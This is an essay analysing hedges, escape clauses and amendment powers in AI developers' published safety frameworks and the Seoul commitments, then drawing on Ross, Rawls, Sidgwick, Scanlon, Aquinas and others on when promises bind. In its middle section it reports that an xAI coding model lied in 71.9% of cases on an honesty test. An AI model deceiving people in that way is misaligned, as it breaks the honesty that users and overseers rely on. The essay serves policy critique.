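# Escape clauses and hedging in corporate safety commitments

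## The parts of a safety commitment and the ways it can be qualified

A corporate safety commitment is a public statement by a company that it will or will not do something to prevent harm. Makers of dangerous products have issued such statements for decades, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have published detailed ones since 2023. Most include a qualification, which is wording that narrows or weakens what the commitment requires. For example, a company might say that it will act "as far as possible", that it "aims to" act, that it will act unless a competitor goes ahead, or that it may revise the whole policy next year.

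AI developers put many of these commitments into a frontier safety framework, a published policy on severe risks from the developer's most capable models, such as the risk that a model helps someone build a biological weapon. Anthropic released its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. Twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to METR's compilation *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR is a research non-profit that promoted these frameworks from the start.

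Amazon's framework is fairly typical. Amazon names capabilities that could cause severe harm to the public, including guiding malicious actors towards chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It tests new frontier models for these capabilities during training and before release. If a model crosses a threshold, the development team adds safeguards and tests again. If the safeguards still fall short, Amazon "will not deploy the model" until it has better ones. Senior executives review the results before launch, and the company revisits the framework at least once a year.

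The central rule of that framework is an if-then commitment. If an AI model has a specified capability, specified safeguards must be in place, with delay if they are not. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. In his example, the "tripwire" capability is advising a malicious actor well enough to give that person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer may deploy a model with this capability only if a determined user would reliably fail to extract such advice, and may store it only if terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain its weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should neither deploy nor store the model until it can, which probably means pausing development once tests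 show that a model is close to the tripwire.

Karnofsky, who was privately urging companies to make commitments of this kind, gave several reasons for doing so. People who disagree about how soon dangerous capabilities will arrive can still agree on what should happen if they do, and a company that thinks they are far off gives up little beyond the cost of testing. The commitment also tells managers which safeguards they will need and roughly when. Anthropic reported that several of its teams had to hire much faster to have a reasonable chance of being ready. Companies might come to compete on safeguards, and regulators might later adopt a rule that industry had already tried. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* (Brittney Gallagher, 2026) describes how regulators partly did so. California, New York and the European Union built legal duties around the frameworks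 but left most of the substance to the companies, which gives a developer a more self-interested reason to want its own framework.

### The parts of a commitment

A complete commitment specifies eight things: whom it binds, what act the company must perform, to whom the company owes it, when it is due, what standard it must meet, what exceptions there are, who decides whether an exception applies, and what follows a breach.

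Amazon's promise covers frontier models "developed by Amazon", so it excludes models that other developers supply through Amazon. The promisee, the person who receives a promise and can release the promisor from it, is harder to identify. A borrower who needs more time has to ask the lender, but a company that has promised something to "the public" has nobody to ask, and in practice it releases itself.

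The act that a company promises needs the same care. Meta promises not to release a model at its "high" risk level and to stop development at its "critical" level. A promise only to withhold release leaves a company free to keep using the model internally. Including a date in a commitment lets readers tell when the company is late. Gallagher reports that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, met its February 2025 deadline with a draft that consisted largely of placeholders, and published a more complete framework six months later. Standards range from numerical ones to phrases with almost no content. Google DeepMind promises to reduce risk to "an acceptable level", and METR notes that there is no consensus on what that means.

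Under OpenAI's framework, an internal advisory group makes recommendations and the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a designated officer decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. The board and a separate oversight trust must also approve when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models pose anyway. If an internal report of a breach is substantiated, both companies promise "appropriate and proportional corrective action". Anthropic will also notify its board if the matter is a material safety risk, and "may" notify the public, but neither company's provisions give outsiders a remedy.

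### Kinds of qualification

The table lists seven kinds of qualification. The competitor clause comes from Anthropic's policy, and the other phrases come from the frameworks that METR excerpts.

| Kind | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged verb | States an aim rather than an act | Google DeepMind, on telling governments about a dangerous model: "we aim to share information" |
| Effort clause | Requires trying to a stated standard rather than achieving a result | Meta, on reducing risk to moderate levels: "to the extent possible" |
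| Escape clause | States a condition under which the company may stop doing what it committed to | Google DeepMind, on going below its recommended security level: if "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks" |
| Competitor clause | Makes a rival's conduct the trigger of an escape clause | Anthropic, on how long it will delay: "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
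| Undefined threshold word | Sets the standard with a word that readers cannot measure | Meta, on when development may resume: once it has identified "adequate mitigations" |
| Discretion | Leaves a judgement to the company | OpenAI, on its chief executive's powers: "accepting any residual risks" |
| Amendment power | Lets the company change the text of its own commitment | OpenAI, on its framework: "a living document and will be updated" |

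Hedged verbs and effort clauses look alike, but outsiders can more easily tell when a company has broken an effort clause. A company that promises to do what is possible breaks its word if it plainly does less. If it "aims to" share information and then does not, it has broken its word only if it never had that aim, which outsiders cannot see. Changing the verb in a commitment can therefore greatly change what it requires. In its 2026 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic says it will "strive to advance" a set of safety measures for the whole industry. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, points out that some of these measures were unilateral commitments in the old policy.

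The strength of a qualified commitment depends on the surrounding text as well as the type of qualification. Meta's "to the extent possible" is part of a procedure under which Meta does not develop the model further until it has adequate mitigations. The phrase would be weak on its own, but here development still stops if Meta's attempt fails. A single commitment can also contain several qualifications. On reporting an imminent catastrophe to the police, xAI writes, "If we determine it is warranted, we may notify". xAI makes the determination, "warranted" is undefined, and "may" would let xAI stay silent even after deciding that a report was warranted.

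The power to amend a commitment can undo any of its other parts, because it changes the text itself rather than how the text applies in a particular case. All twelve frameworks in METR's compilation provide for updates, while nine include conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. Anthropic's changelog lists nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them from 2026. But Anthropic's board must approve any change, and the company must publish the new text and a record of the differences by the day it takes effect, so readers can see what was removed.

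### Qualifications that tell the reader something

Some qualifications show how much risk a company has agreed to tolerate. xAI's framework permits deployment only if a model lies in fewer than half of the cases on MASK, a test of honesty. A reader may well think that limit far too generous, but can compare it with a model's score. Gallagher made this comparison for Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that xAI released a week after publishing the limit and that lied in 71.9% of cases. The limit did not prevent the release, but it made the conflict visible to an outsider within days. xAI replied that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding, an exception that Gallagher disputes.

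Vaguer wording produces a different kind of dispute, over when a commitment applies. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model classed as "High" in cybersecurity capability. Gallagher read OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as requiring safeguards at that level against misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of goals its developer did not intend. OpenAI answered that the wording was "ambiguous" and that the safeguards were required only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods, which the company had no robust way to measure. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, thought the wording was clear. No independent body existed to settle the disagreement before the release.

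Even an openly non-binding goal can be informative if the company is precise about everything else. Anthropic describes the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a companion to its main policy, as "not hard commitments but rather public goals". One of them concerned jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) gives the original goal, which was to build an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the outside participants in the company's reward programme combined. Anthropic set a target date of 1 January 2027, planned a report comparing the two sets of findings, and said it had "moderate confidence" of success. It declared the goal complete on 6 October 2026. Although Anthropic was assessing its own work, readers had known since February what would count as failure, which they could not learn from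 a statement like "We aim to share information".

It is more useful to distinguish qualifications by whether others can check them than by how strong their wording is. A precise condition tells readers, in verifiable terms, when the company will act otherwise. Words like "adequate" and "appropriate" mostly reduce what anyone can check, even when the verb is "will".

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

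On 21 May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and China's Zhipu.ai. Four more companies joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in early 2025.

The strongest promise in AGORA's archived copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is conditional and appears in the fourth of eight paragraphs. "In the extreme", the companies "commit not to develop or deploy" a model at all. The condition is that safeguards "cannot be applied" that would hold its dangers under "the thresholds".

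The verb here is flat. Two sentences earlier the companies only describe processes they "intend to follow", which is a hedge, but here they "commit". The act is broad as well, since it includes development, and "at all" excludes a limited launch. The qualifications come from the words around them:

- "In the extreme" has no definition. It may simply describe the situation that the condition goes on to specify, or it may confine the promise to the worst of such situations. A company that wanted to proceed could argue for the narrower reading.
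- "Cannot be applied" makes the promise depend on impossibility. A company that could add safeguards but has not yet done so does not meet the condition. The preceding sentence deals with that company, which may continue "only if they assess" that the remaining risk would stay below the thresholds. "They" are the companies, so this is discretion.
- "The thresholds" are for each company to write, with input from governments "as appropriate". Until a company has written them, the promise has no fixed content.

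The text contains other qualifications. The second paragraph refers to "severe" risks that would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated", but the text defines neither "severe" nor "adequately". The opening passage lets the companies change their approaches, which "may evolve in the future", but they must publish the change and their reasons. OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, Anna Makanju, praised this flexibility in the UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). The companies may also withhold information from the public if disclosing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit. The text has no competitor clause that excuses a company because a rival has gone ahead. It also sets no penalty, since the commitments are voluntary and the companies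 oversee their own adherence.

Other parts of the text leave less room for interpretation. Companies should explain how they chose their thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable risk, and it "should be possible to assess" whether a model has breached a threshold. A company that did all this would turn an open-ended word into a precise condition. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) addresses the discretion in "only if they assess" and proposes that companies disclose, before a large training run, the computing power and capability level they expect and how they will monitor risk during the run. The company would still make the assessment, but others could see the information behind it.

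The summary at the top of the press release left out most of this detail. In it, the companies promised not to proceed "if the risks cannot be sufficiently mitigated". The word "sufficiently" replaced the thresholds and was not defined.

Anthropic's safety policy also gave an impression that differed from its text. In February 2026, the company dropped its pledge to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. Karnofsky, in a personal post titled *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. He conceded that readers could easily have read the policy as "binding ourselves to the mast", as Ulysses did so that he could not give in to the Sirens. A commenter on the post on LessWrong, a discussion forum, objected that if the commitment had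 always depended on other companies, Anthropic could have said so directly in the policy.

An unqualified safety commitment is the easiest kind to hold a company to and the hardest to abandon quietly, but it can also distort the company's judgement of the facts. A company that must act whenever a stated condition is met, without exception, has a motive to deny that the condition has been met. Karnofsky, whom Gallagher quotes, recalled "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" under Anthropic's old policy, though he did not think the company had made unreasonable calls as a result. A written exception eases that pressure and lets outsiders object to its terms beforehand. It also gives the company an excuse that it wrote itself and, under most of the arrangements described above, could decide when to use.

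## Which exceptions a promise carries without stating them

Almost everyone accepts that a promise has some exceptions even if the promisor names none. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), the British moral philosopher Ross describes a man who has promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose, but could prevent a serious accident by missing the appointment. Ross thinks the man should miss it, although he never said "unless there is an accident". On Ross's reading, Immanuel Kant disagreed and held that the duty to keep a promise never gives way to the duty to relieve distress.

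Philosophers who reject Kant's view still disagree about which exceptions apply to a promise with no stated exceptions, and why. Suppose a company promises, "We will not sell this product until its safeguard works." A rival then starts selling a similar product with weaker protection. The company's safeguard is unfinished but already better than the rival's, and its managers believe the public would be somewhat safer if customers bought from them instead. May the company sell its product now?

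### "It was better on the whole"

The managers are arguing that selling now would do more good than waiting. John Rawls, in *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955), denied that a promisor may use this argument, even when it is true. He separated the reasons for having a practice from the reasons for an act within it. People may argue that chess would be a better game with different rules, but a player cannot give that as a reason for making a particular move. Similarly, people have good reason to want promisors to give up the freedom to do whatever seems best at the time, because others can then plan ahead. Someone who breaks a promise and says only that it was best on the whole has not understood what "I promise" means, and we correct children who make this mistake.

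Rawls thought that the practice of promising includes excuses, and that one may be that keeping the promise would have had extremely severe consequences. So the managers may ask whether waiting would be disastrous, but not whether selling would be slightly better.

Ross reaches much the same result by weighing duties against each other. He calls keeping a promise a prima facie duty, which a person must carry out unless a weightier duty conflicts with it. If keeping a promise to A would produce 1,000 units of good for A, and breaking it would produce 1,001 for B, Ross thinks the promisor should keep it, and that only a much larger difference would justify a breach. He says the same if the 1,001 units would go to A. This second case is closer to the company's, since its managers claim that selling would benefit the public, to whom they made the promise.

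Utilitarians, who judge acts by their total consequences, replied that these sums leave out the effect on trust. If keeping the promise adds x units by strengthening trust and breaking it destroys y, the totals are 1,000 + x and 1,001 − y, and keeping it usually has the higher total. Ross answered by raising the gain from the breach to 1,000 + x + y + z. Even after the loss of trust, breaking the promise then produces z more units than keeping it, and a utilitarian must recommend it however small z is. Rawls agreed that a promisor cannot defend a breach this way, though he found the case unrealistic. He suspected that a fuller description would show either an ordinary excuse or circumstances so peculiar that the practice of promising no longer applied.

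Ross also imagined two men dying alone, one of whom has promised the other something. Breaking the promise would damage nobody else's trust, yet the duty seems just as strong. This matters for companies because they could break many safety commitments in private. An AI developer that has promised not to use a dangerous model internally should keep its word even if no outsider would ever find out.

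The legal philosopher Joseph Raz would rule out more of the managers' reasons than Ross would. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008), Raz held that a promise creates both a reason to do the promised act and an "exclusionary" reason, which is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. Ross would let the managers count lost sales but would expect them to weigh little against the promise. Raz would probably not let them count lost sales at all, since the company knew when it promised that delay would cost money. He excludes most contrary reasons but not all, so a grave enough danger could still count.

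### Severe harm and changed circumstances

For Ross, helping others takes priority over a promise only when the good is very great and the promise comparatively trivial. A promise to withhold a dangerous product is not trivial. Ross also thinks the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to benefit them, which here supports waiting. If the unfinished safeguard fails, the company's own product will hurt someone, and the company would have to justify this by pointing to injuries that the rival's product would otherwise have caused. It would need strong evidence that the rival's product was doing grave harm and that customers would switch. Ross offers no formula for the comparison and calls such judgements highly fallible, and they are likely to be worse when the person judging profits from one of the answers.

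The managers might argue instead that circumstances have changed. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics*, thought that when circumstances change greatly, probably everyone would agree that the promisee ought to release the promisor. If the promisee refuses, some people would still hold the promisor to his word. Others would say the obligation has ended, perhaps because every agreement carries an unstated condition that material circumstances stay much the same. Sidgwick objected that such a condition makes the duty much less definite. A company in a fast-moving market could nearly always find some change to point to.

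Rawls accepted something close to an unstated condition on promises. He thought every practice assumes background circumstances that nobody can state in full, and that if those circumstances change, a promisor may be freed from the promise even though no rule covers the case. But a rival's release of a less safe product is an ordinary event in a competitive industry, so a promise to wait for a safeguard would be worth little if the first such release ended it.

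The managers have a better case if the rival has made the delay pointless, for example by making the same hazard available to everyone. Even then, Sidgwick would not readily excuse them. A promisor undertakes to do a particular thing, not to pursue the promisee's purpose, and ordinarily must still do it after he stops believing that it serves that purpose. The managers therefore can't justify selling just by saying that they promised to wait for the sake of safety and that safety now favours selling. Sidgwick makes an exception when circumstances have changed materially and the promisee is dead or out of reach, so nobody can revise the promise. Most people would then ask what the promisee would have wanted, though Sidgwick warns that this makes the obligation very vague.

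The company and the public may both have assumed that rivals would hold back too. Sidgwick tentatively suggests that when nobody caused such a mistake deliberately, most people would still consider the promise binding "unless it was expressly conditional". A company that would wait only if its rivals did therefore has a strong reason to say so at the start.

Burden on the promisor is a weaker excuse. Sidgwick says that a promise does not lapse because it was foolish or burdensome, though many conscientious people would accept a breach if the sacrifice were very disproportionate to the gain. Lost sales are a normal consequence of keeping a promise to delay. Bankruptcy might be a disproportionate sacrifice, but the company would have to weigh it against the injuries that waiting prevents. Sidgwick found no clear consensus on changed circumstances or disproportionate sacrifice. He thought people's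 confidence in the rule that promises ought to be kept turned into "hesitation and perplexity" once they considered such cases.

### What both sides understood

Some exceptions are part of a promise from the beginning because both sides took them for granted. For Sidgwick, a promisor must do what he and the promisee both understood him to be promising, whether or not they said it. If they understood the words differently, Sidgwick asks what an average person would have expected, given how people normally use the words. Someone who meant something unusual without expressly saying so should bear any resulting loss.

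Managers who privately assumed the exception "unless a rival goes first" therefore cannot rely on it unless they show that ordinary readers assumed it too. That might be possible in an industry whose pledges everyone expects to lapse under pressure. Sidgwick describes how such a situation comes about when he discusses the formal promises people must make to the community to obtain an office or payment. Because the rewards are large, even fairly conscientious people take the words in a strained sense, and after enough of them have done so, the promises may become "mere forms". A promisor may adopt the looser understanding once everyone shares it, but Sidgwick finds the obligation hard to determine while part of the community still takes the words strictly.

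Corporate safety commitments are probably still at that intermediate stage, since a competitor may discount a pledge that a member of the public takes literally. But companies have less excuse for ambiguity than the people Sidgwick had in mind, because they usually write their own pledges, while those people had to use a fixed form of words.

### Release, notice and repair

The exceptions so far depend on the promisor's reasons or on the meaning of the words. A promisee can also simply let the promisor off. The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon built this into his Principle F of 1998, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes in full. It applies when all of these conditions hold:

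1. Freely and on purpose, A gets B to expect that A will do X unless B agrees to let A off.
2. A knows that B wants assurance about this.
3. A acts in order to give that assurance, and has good reason to think that he or she has given it.
4. B knows that A has these intentions and beliefs.
5. A intends B to know this, and knows that B does.
6. B knows that A has this knowledge and intention.

A must then do X unless B consents to A not doing it or there is a "special justification", which the principle does not define. Competition would be unlikely to qualify in the company's case, because readers of the promise wanted assurance that the company would not give in to pressure to sell early.

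Scanlon thinks promises matter because people need to rely on expectations about what others will do. In *A simple theory of promising*, Owens (2006) argues that people often want authority over what others do, and that a promise gives it to them. If you promise me a lift home, I gain the right to require you to drive me. On this view, the managers may be correct that selling would be safer and still have no right to decide the matter, because their promise gave that right to the promisee.

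Owens contrasts promises with predictions and statements of intention. Someone who tells the organiser of a demonstration that he will probably join the coach party must be sincere, have good grounds and warn her if he changes his mind. Once he has warned her he may stay at home, which he could not do if he had promised to come. He can even announce a firm decision and avoid the obligation to come by adding "but I'm not promising". Lecture notes from Pomona College's *Hume, Kant, & Nietzsche* (2023) find a similar distinction in Scanlon's theory, where Principle F requires performance but a warning is enough under his other principles.

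A company that wrote "we intend to wait" could have met its obligations by promptly announcing a change of plan, but one that wrote "we will not sell" could not meet them by announcing the sale a month ahead.

A company that has an excuse for breaking a promise still owes notice. Even a person who only makes a prediction must warn those who are relying on it, so a promisor can hardly owe less. If Rawls is right that only certain excuses count, the company must also say which one it is using and give the facts that support it. Ross thinks that someone who rightly breaks a promise should feel compunction and has a duty "to make up somehow to the promisee". The company might limit sales until the safeguard works, pay for independent tests, or compensate anyone who is hurt because it did not wait.

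### Who holds a public pledge

It is unclear who could release a company from a public pledge, and one might even doubt that the pledge is a promise. The philosopher Stephen Darwall, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compares a promise to a gift, which exists only if the recipient accepts it or at least does not refuse it. Most of the public has never heard of any given safety framework, and so has had no chance to accept or refuse it. Hallie Liberto argues from a series of cases that a promisee may be absent, or not yet specified, when the obligation begins, and may accept later. If she is right, someone who first reads the pledge a year after publication can still become a promisee. Kyle Fruh argues that an oath binds with no promisee at all. If so, nobody could release a company that had sworn one.

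The company cannot reasonably release itself from its pledge. Thomas Hobbes wrote that a person who is bound only to himself is not bound, because whoever can bind can also release. When a board approves an exception to its own pledge, it changes the text without the agreement of the people who received the pledge.

A government has a better claim to speak for the public. The British and South Korean governments, which announced the Seoul commitments, could plausibly agree to a change on behalf of their own citizens, but not for people elsewhere whom a dangerous model might harm. Where no government has that role, the company is much like Sidgwick's promisor who cannot reach the promisee, and has to ask what the public would have wanted. It can rely less on guesswork by publishing the proposed exception before using it and responding to objections. However, silence would not be consent, and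 the company would still be interpreting the replies itself.

People who relied on the pledge may have a stronger claim than others. Suppose an engineer turned down a better-paid job to join the company because of its promise, while a newspaper reader saw the promise, felt reassured and changed nothing. According to the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, a promise invites someone to plan around it, and breaking it wrongs a person who did so and lost as a result. On this view, breaking the promise would wrong the engineer but not the reader. Scanlon doesn't require such a loss. In one of his examples, recounted by Pomona College, a man asks you to promise not to tell an embarrassing story about him. He would have done nothing differently without the promise, but you would still wrong him by telling the story.

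Scanlon's example suggests that the reader has a complaint too, and that reliance gives the engineer a further claim for what she lost. Reliance also has separate weight in contract law, where a court may enforce a promise because the promisee acted on it, according to Open Casebook's *Grounds for Enforcement*. The engineer's complaint is more serious if the company never meant to wait. In *Scanlon's Principle M*, Lee reproduces a rule against getting someone to act by raising an expectation one does not intend to meet, when that person will foreseeably suffer significant loss.

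Someone who has never heard of the pledge has formed no expectations based on it, so she has no claim under Principle F. If the product injures her, her complaint is that the company harmed her, which it had a duty not to do regardless of what it had promised.

Theories based on expectation seem to let a company free itself from new pledges by breaking enough old ones. Scanlon himself discusses a "profligate pal" who has broken so many promises that nobody believes the next one. If no one expects him to keep it, it is hard to see why he must. Owens's account avoids this problem, because people can have a right to something without expecting to get it.

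### Whether to state the exceptions

The main argument for stating exceptions is that omitting a known one misleads readers. If a company says it will wait to sell, without stating that it would sell if a rival did, it leads readers to expect something it does not intend. Readers who know the condition can plan for it, object to it or decide that the promise is worth little. Sidgwick similarly thought that when the meaning of a formal promise had loosened over time, it was always desirable to change the wording to match. A written condition also prevents later arguments about what everyone had assumed, such as the dispute over whether Anthropic's pause pledge always depended on other developers.

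The usual reply is that a written exception invites people to use it. A company that relies on an unwritten excuse has to admit that it is departing from its word, defend the decision and make amends. A company that uses a written exception has not broken its promise and may feel that it owes no explanation or amends. Its managers will probably think of using the clause sooner than they would have thought of breaking a promise. The company also cannot list every exception if Rawls is right that nobody can fully state the background to a practice.

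Rawls's discussion of punishment suggests a way to tell which exceptions are worth having. He imagined an institution called "telishment", under which officials could frame an innocent person whenever they thought that society would benefit. The institution looks much worse than a single case might once its powers are public, because nobody could check the officials or know whether a convicted person was guilty. A company can test an exception in the same way, by imagining it in print and asking whether the promise would still be worth anything to the people who received it. If the company would be embarrassed to print the exception, it should not rely on it unprinted either. For example, a promise to wait would survive mostly intact with the exception "unless a court orders us to supply the product", but would become little more than a statement of intention with "unless we judge that selling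 is better".

The reply that stating an exception invites its use applies most strongly to broad exceptions that a company can invoke without further obligation. A company can instead write a narrow exception and require itself to give notice, explain its reasons and make amends whenever it invokes it. It can leave real emergencies unstated, since readers will allow for them anyway. But a rival's release is too easy to foresee to be left unstated, and a company that didn't mention rivals when it made the promise will struggle to argue that their conduct is a change of circumstances.

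## Vows, and promises to try

A company could treat its commitment as a vow, which is stronger than an ordinary promise, if it wants people to believe it will hold back even when a rival does not. If it doubts it can deliver, it could make a weaker commitment and promise only to try. Philosophers and religious authorities have written a good deal about both vows and promises to try, and their arguments help in judging effort clauses such as "as far as possible".

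### Vows and who can release them

The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas defined a vow as a promise made to God. In *Question 88. Vows*, New Advent's English text of this part of his *Summa Theologiae*, he says that a vow requires deliberation, a decision and a promise, and that a person can make one silently. We make promises to other people for their benefit, since they gain from what we do and from being sure of it beforehand. God needs neither the act nor the assurance, so Aquinas thinks a vow benefits the person who makes it, by fixing the will "immovably" on something good.

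An unqualified corporate pledge resembles a vow in two ways. It is hard to say who could release the company, and part of the point is to stop managers from giving way later, when they will want to. Karnofsky used the image of Ulysses at the mast to describe how readers understood Anthropic's policy, and that image fits a vow better than a promise. Unlike a vow, though, the pledge benefits the public by assuring it, so the company also owes what any promisor owes.

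Aquinas considers the objection that vows are dangerous because leaving a good deed undone becomes a sin once you have vowed to do it. He replies that the danger comes from the person who breaks the vow, not from the vow itself. He compares making a vow to riding a horse, which is worthwhile even though riders sometimes fall, rather than to crossing a tottering bridge, which is unwise because the bridge itself is dangerous. This reply is less convincing when a company's pledge puts pressure on its staff to play down test results, because the pledge then does some harm even if the company never breaks it.

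Even a vow has exceptions. In the Book of Judges, Jephthah vows that if he wins a battle he will sacrifice whatever first comes out of his house to meet him, and his daughter comes out. Aquinas thinks he should not have kept the vow. Aquinas also holds that a person whose vow becomes impossible must still do what he can. Suppose a man vows to enter a monastery and the monks refuse him. He must look for another monastery if he chiefly wanted a religious life, but not if he chiefly wanted to join that particular one. If the vow became impossible through his own fault, he must also do penance. By the same reasoning, a company that cannot build a particular safeguard it promised should look for another way to protect the same people.

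Aquinas also describes how a person can get out of a vow, which he compares to a law that the person makes for himself. A law does good in most cases but not all, so someone has to decide when it should not apply. The Church can release the person entirely (dispensation) or replace the vow with a different obligation (commutation). It can do either if keeping the vow would, in that case, be evil, useless or an obstacle to a greater good.

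"A greater good" is a much looser ground than the extremely severe consequences that Rawls had in mind, so a lot depends on who applies it. Aquinas gives the decision to a prelate, a senior churchman who stands in God's place and therefore acts for the promisee. The person who made the vow may rely on his own judgement only if the act is clearly unlawful and he cannot reach a prelate. Aquinas also held that a dispensation without any apparent cause does not excuse the person who uses it, against some writers who thought prelates could release people from vows at will. He thought that no official could release a monk from his solemn vow of chastity, even if the monk's marriage would bring peace to his country.

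Jewish law likewise lets someone else decide whether to release a person from a vow. A person who regrets a vow can ask a sage or three laypeople to annul it, and they may do so, traditionally after finding some consideration that would have stopped him from making it. In the most familiar wording of Kol Nidre, the declaration that opens the evening service of Yom Kippur, the congregation disowns the vows it may make in the coming year. Rabbinic authorities restrict this to vows that concern only the person and God, so it does not cancel a promise to somebody else.

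A company that reserves the power to amend its framework resembles someone reciting Kol Nidre, because it declares in advance that its commitments may lapse. But the rabbis did not apply the declaration to obligations that other people rely on, and people rely on safety commitments. A board that approves an exception to its own pledge also has no equivalent of the prelate or the sage, though the company could require an outside body to agree that there are grounds for the exception.

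### Promising against the evidence

Few companies would vow anything, partly because they doubt they would keep the vow. Couples who marry face the same difficulty. In *Belief and Difficult Action*, the philosopher Marušić (2012) imagines someone about to promise to stay with a spouse for life. This person knows the divorce rates and has no special reason to expect to do better than other committed couples.

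Two plausible principles conflict. The first is that a promise is sincere only if the person making it believes he will keep it. Marušić defends this by pointing out that "I promise to stay" means the same as "I will stay, I promise", which includes a flat statement about the future. The second is that nobody should believe something that the evidence suggests is likely to be false. Even a one-in-three chance of failure is enough to create this conflict, since you could not sincerely say that a train will be on time if you thought it had only a 66% chance of being on time. So someone with evidence that he may well fail must either believe against that evidence or promise insincerely.

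Marušić denies that a weaker attitude, such as aiming to do something, is enough for a sincere promise to do it, because people can aim at things they do not control and can have aims that conflict. He accepts that "I intend to stay, but I probably won't" makes sense, but only because "I intend" there expresses less than a full intention. This helps explain why a company that writes "we aim to" gives so little assurance.

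Marušić's own solution, in *Promising against the Evidence* (2013), is to reject the second principle for some beliefs about our own actions. He argues that when it is up to us whether to do something, our practical reasons for doing it partly determine whether we may rationally believe that we will. By "up to us" he means that we would fail only if we stopped trying. Giving up smoking is up to the smoker, however hard it is, but getting into Yale Law School is not up to the applicant, who may do everything right and still lose to better candidates.

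The evidence still matters. In an interview with Marshall, *evidence agency and bad faith*, Marušić describes a runner who has an 80% chance of winning a starting place in a marathon lottery and, given a place, an 80% chance of running the race. The runner can't decide to win a place, so has to decide to run on condition of getting one. But deciding to run on condition of running would be absurd. The runner should treat the 20% risk of not running after winning a place as a measure of how difficult the race will be, and train for it.

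The main objection is about the people who rely on the promise. D'Cruz and Kalef (2015), in *Promising to Try*, discuss Professor Procrastinate, who has a poor record of putting off work and is thinking of promising to write a review. Marušić would let him promise if he took that record seriously when planning the work and so came to believe that he would finish. D'Cruz and Kalef reply that anyone who accepted the promise, made no backup plan and later learned of the record could fairly rebuke him. The review's importance gives him a reason to resolve to write it, but does not entitle him to invite someone else to depend on it. They would let him promise only if he had evidence that this time was different, such as a plan unlike those that usually fail. They make an exception for emergencies, such as when a parent promises outright to catch a child who will not otherwise jump from a burning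 building.

Liberman (2019), in *Permissible Promise-Making Under Uncertainty*, applies a similar standard to election promises and distinguishes doubts by their source. A candidate who fears that the legislature will block her plan can still be fully committed to it, and only has to make sure voters know the risk. But one who suspects she will give in to temptation either lacks the commitment a promise requires or has an unrealistic view of her own strength.

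Marušić thinks such standards give too much weight to prediction, because it can be very important to do something that people often fail to do. That is a good argument about what to decide, but D'Cruz and Kalef already accept that we may resolve to do things we might fail at. Their view seems better for public safety commitments, because people who rely on a commitment cannot see how firmly the managers have resolved to keep it.

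A company would prepare in much the same way under either view. If it knows that other firms have given in to competitive pressure, Marušić would have it prepare for the difficulty, and D'Cruz and Kalef would ask what makes it different from those firms. It could satisfy both by arranging enough finance to survive a long delay, or by giving an outside body the power to block a sale.

### When a promise to try is enough

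D'Cruz and Kalef think that someone in Procrastinate's position should promise to try. Suppose a friend with an unreliable car promises to try to collect you from the station at five. By saying "try", he is warning you about the car so that you can make other arrangements. He doesn't need the word to cover an earthquake, which would excuse him even from an outright promise. In another of their cases, an Olympic luger's daughter begs her to promise a gold medal. The luger promises to try because her rivals might be better or she might be injured, not because she means to hold anything back.

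They defend some promises to try even when the only threat to success is the promisor's own will. A child in the confessional may promise to try never to lie again, since hardly anybody manages that. A piano student whose teacher demands three hours of practice a day until a recital may also promise only to try, because she is entitled to care about other things and could not list in advance every exam or bout of misery that ought to excuse her.

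Marušić (2017), in *What's wrong with promising to try?*, argues that a promise to try is always wrong when the act is entirely up to the promisor, because it disguises a choice as something that circumstances might prevent. In the interview with Marshall, he says it makes sense to promise to try to meet someone at two o'clock if the train may be late, but promising to try to be faithful wrongly suggests that something could prevent it. He had earlier put the point as a dilemma. If the promise commits you to keep trying, you have in effect promised the act itself, because you can fail only by stopping. If it allows you to stop, you have promised very little.

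Marušić and his critics disagree about how to treat weakness of will, but not about a car salesman whom D'Cruz and Kalef describe. The salesman takes a small deposit on Friday and promises to try to hold the car until the customer returns with the rest of the money on Monday. Not selling a car normally takes little effort, so the customer will assume that some obstacle might get in the way, when the salesman simply wants to be free to accept a higher offer. D'Cruz and Kalef call this dishonest.

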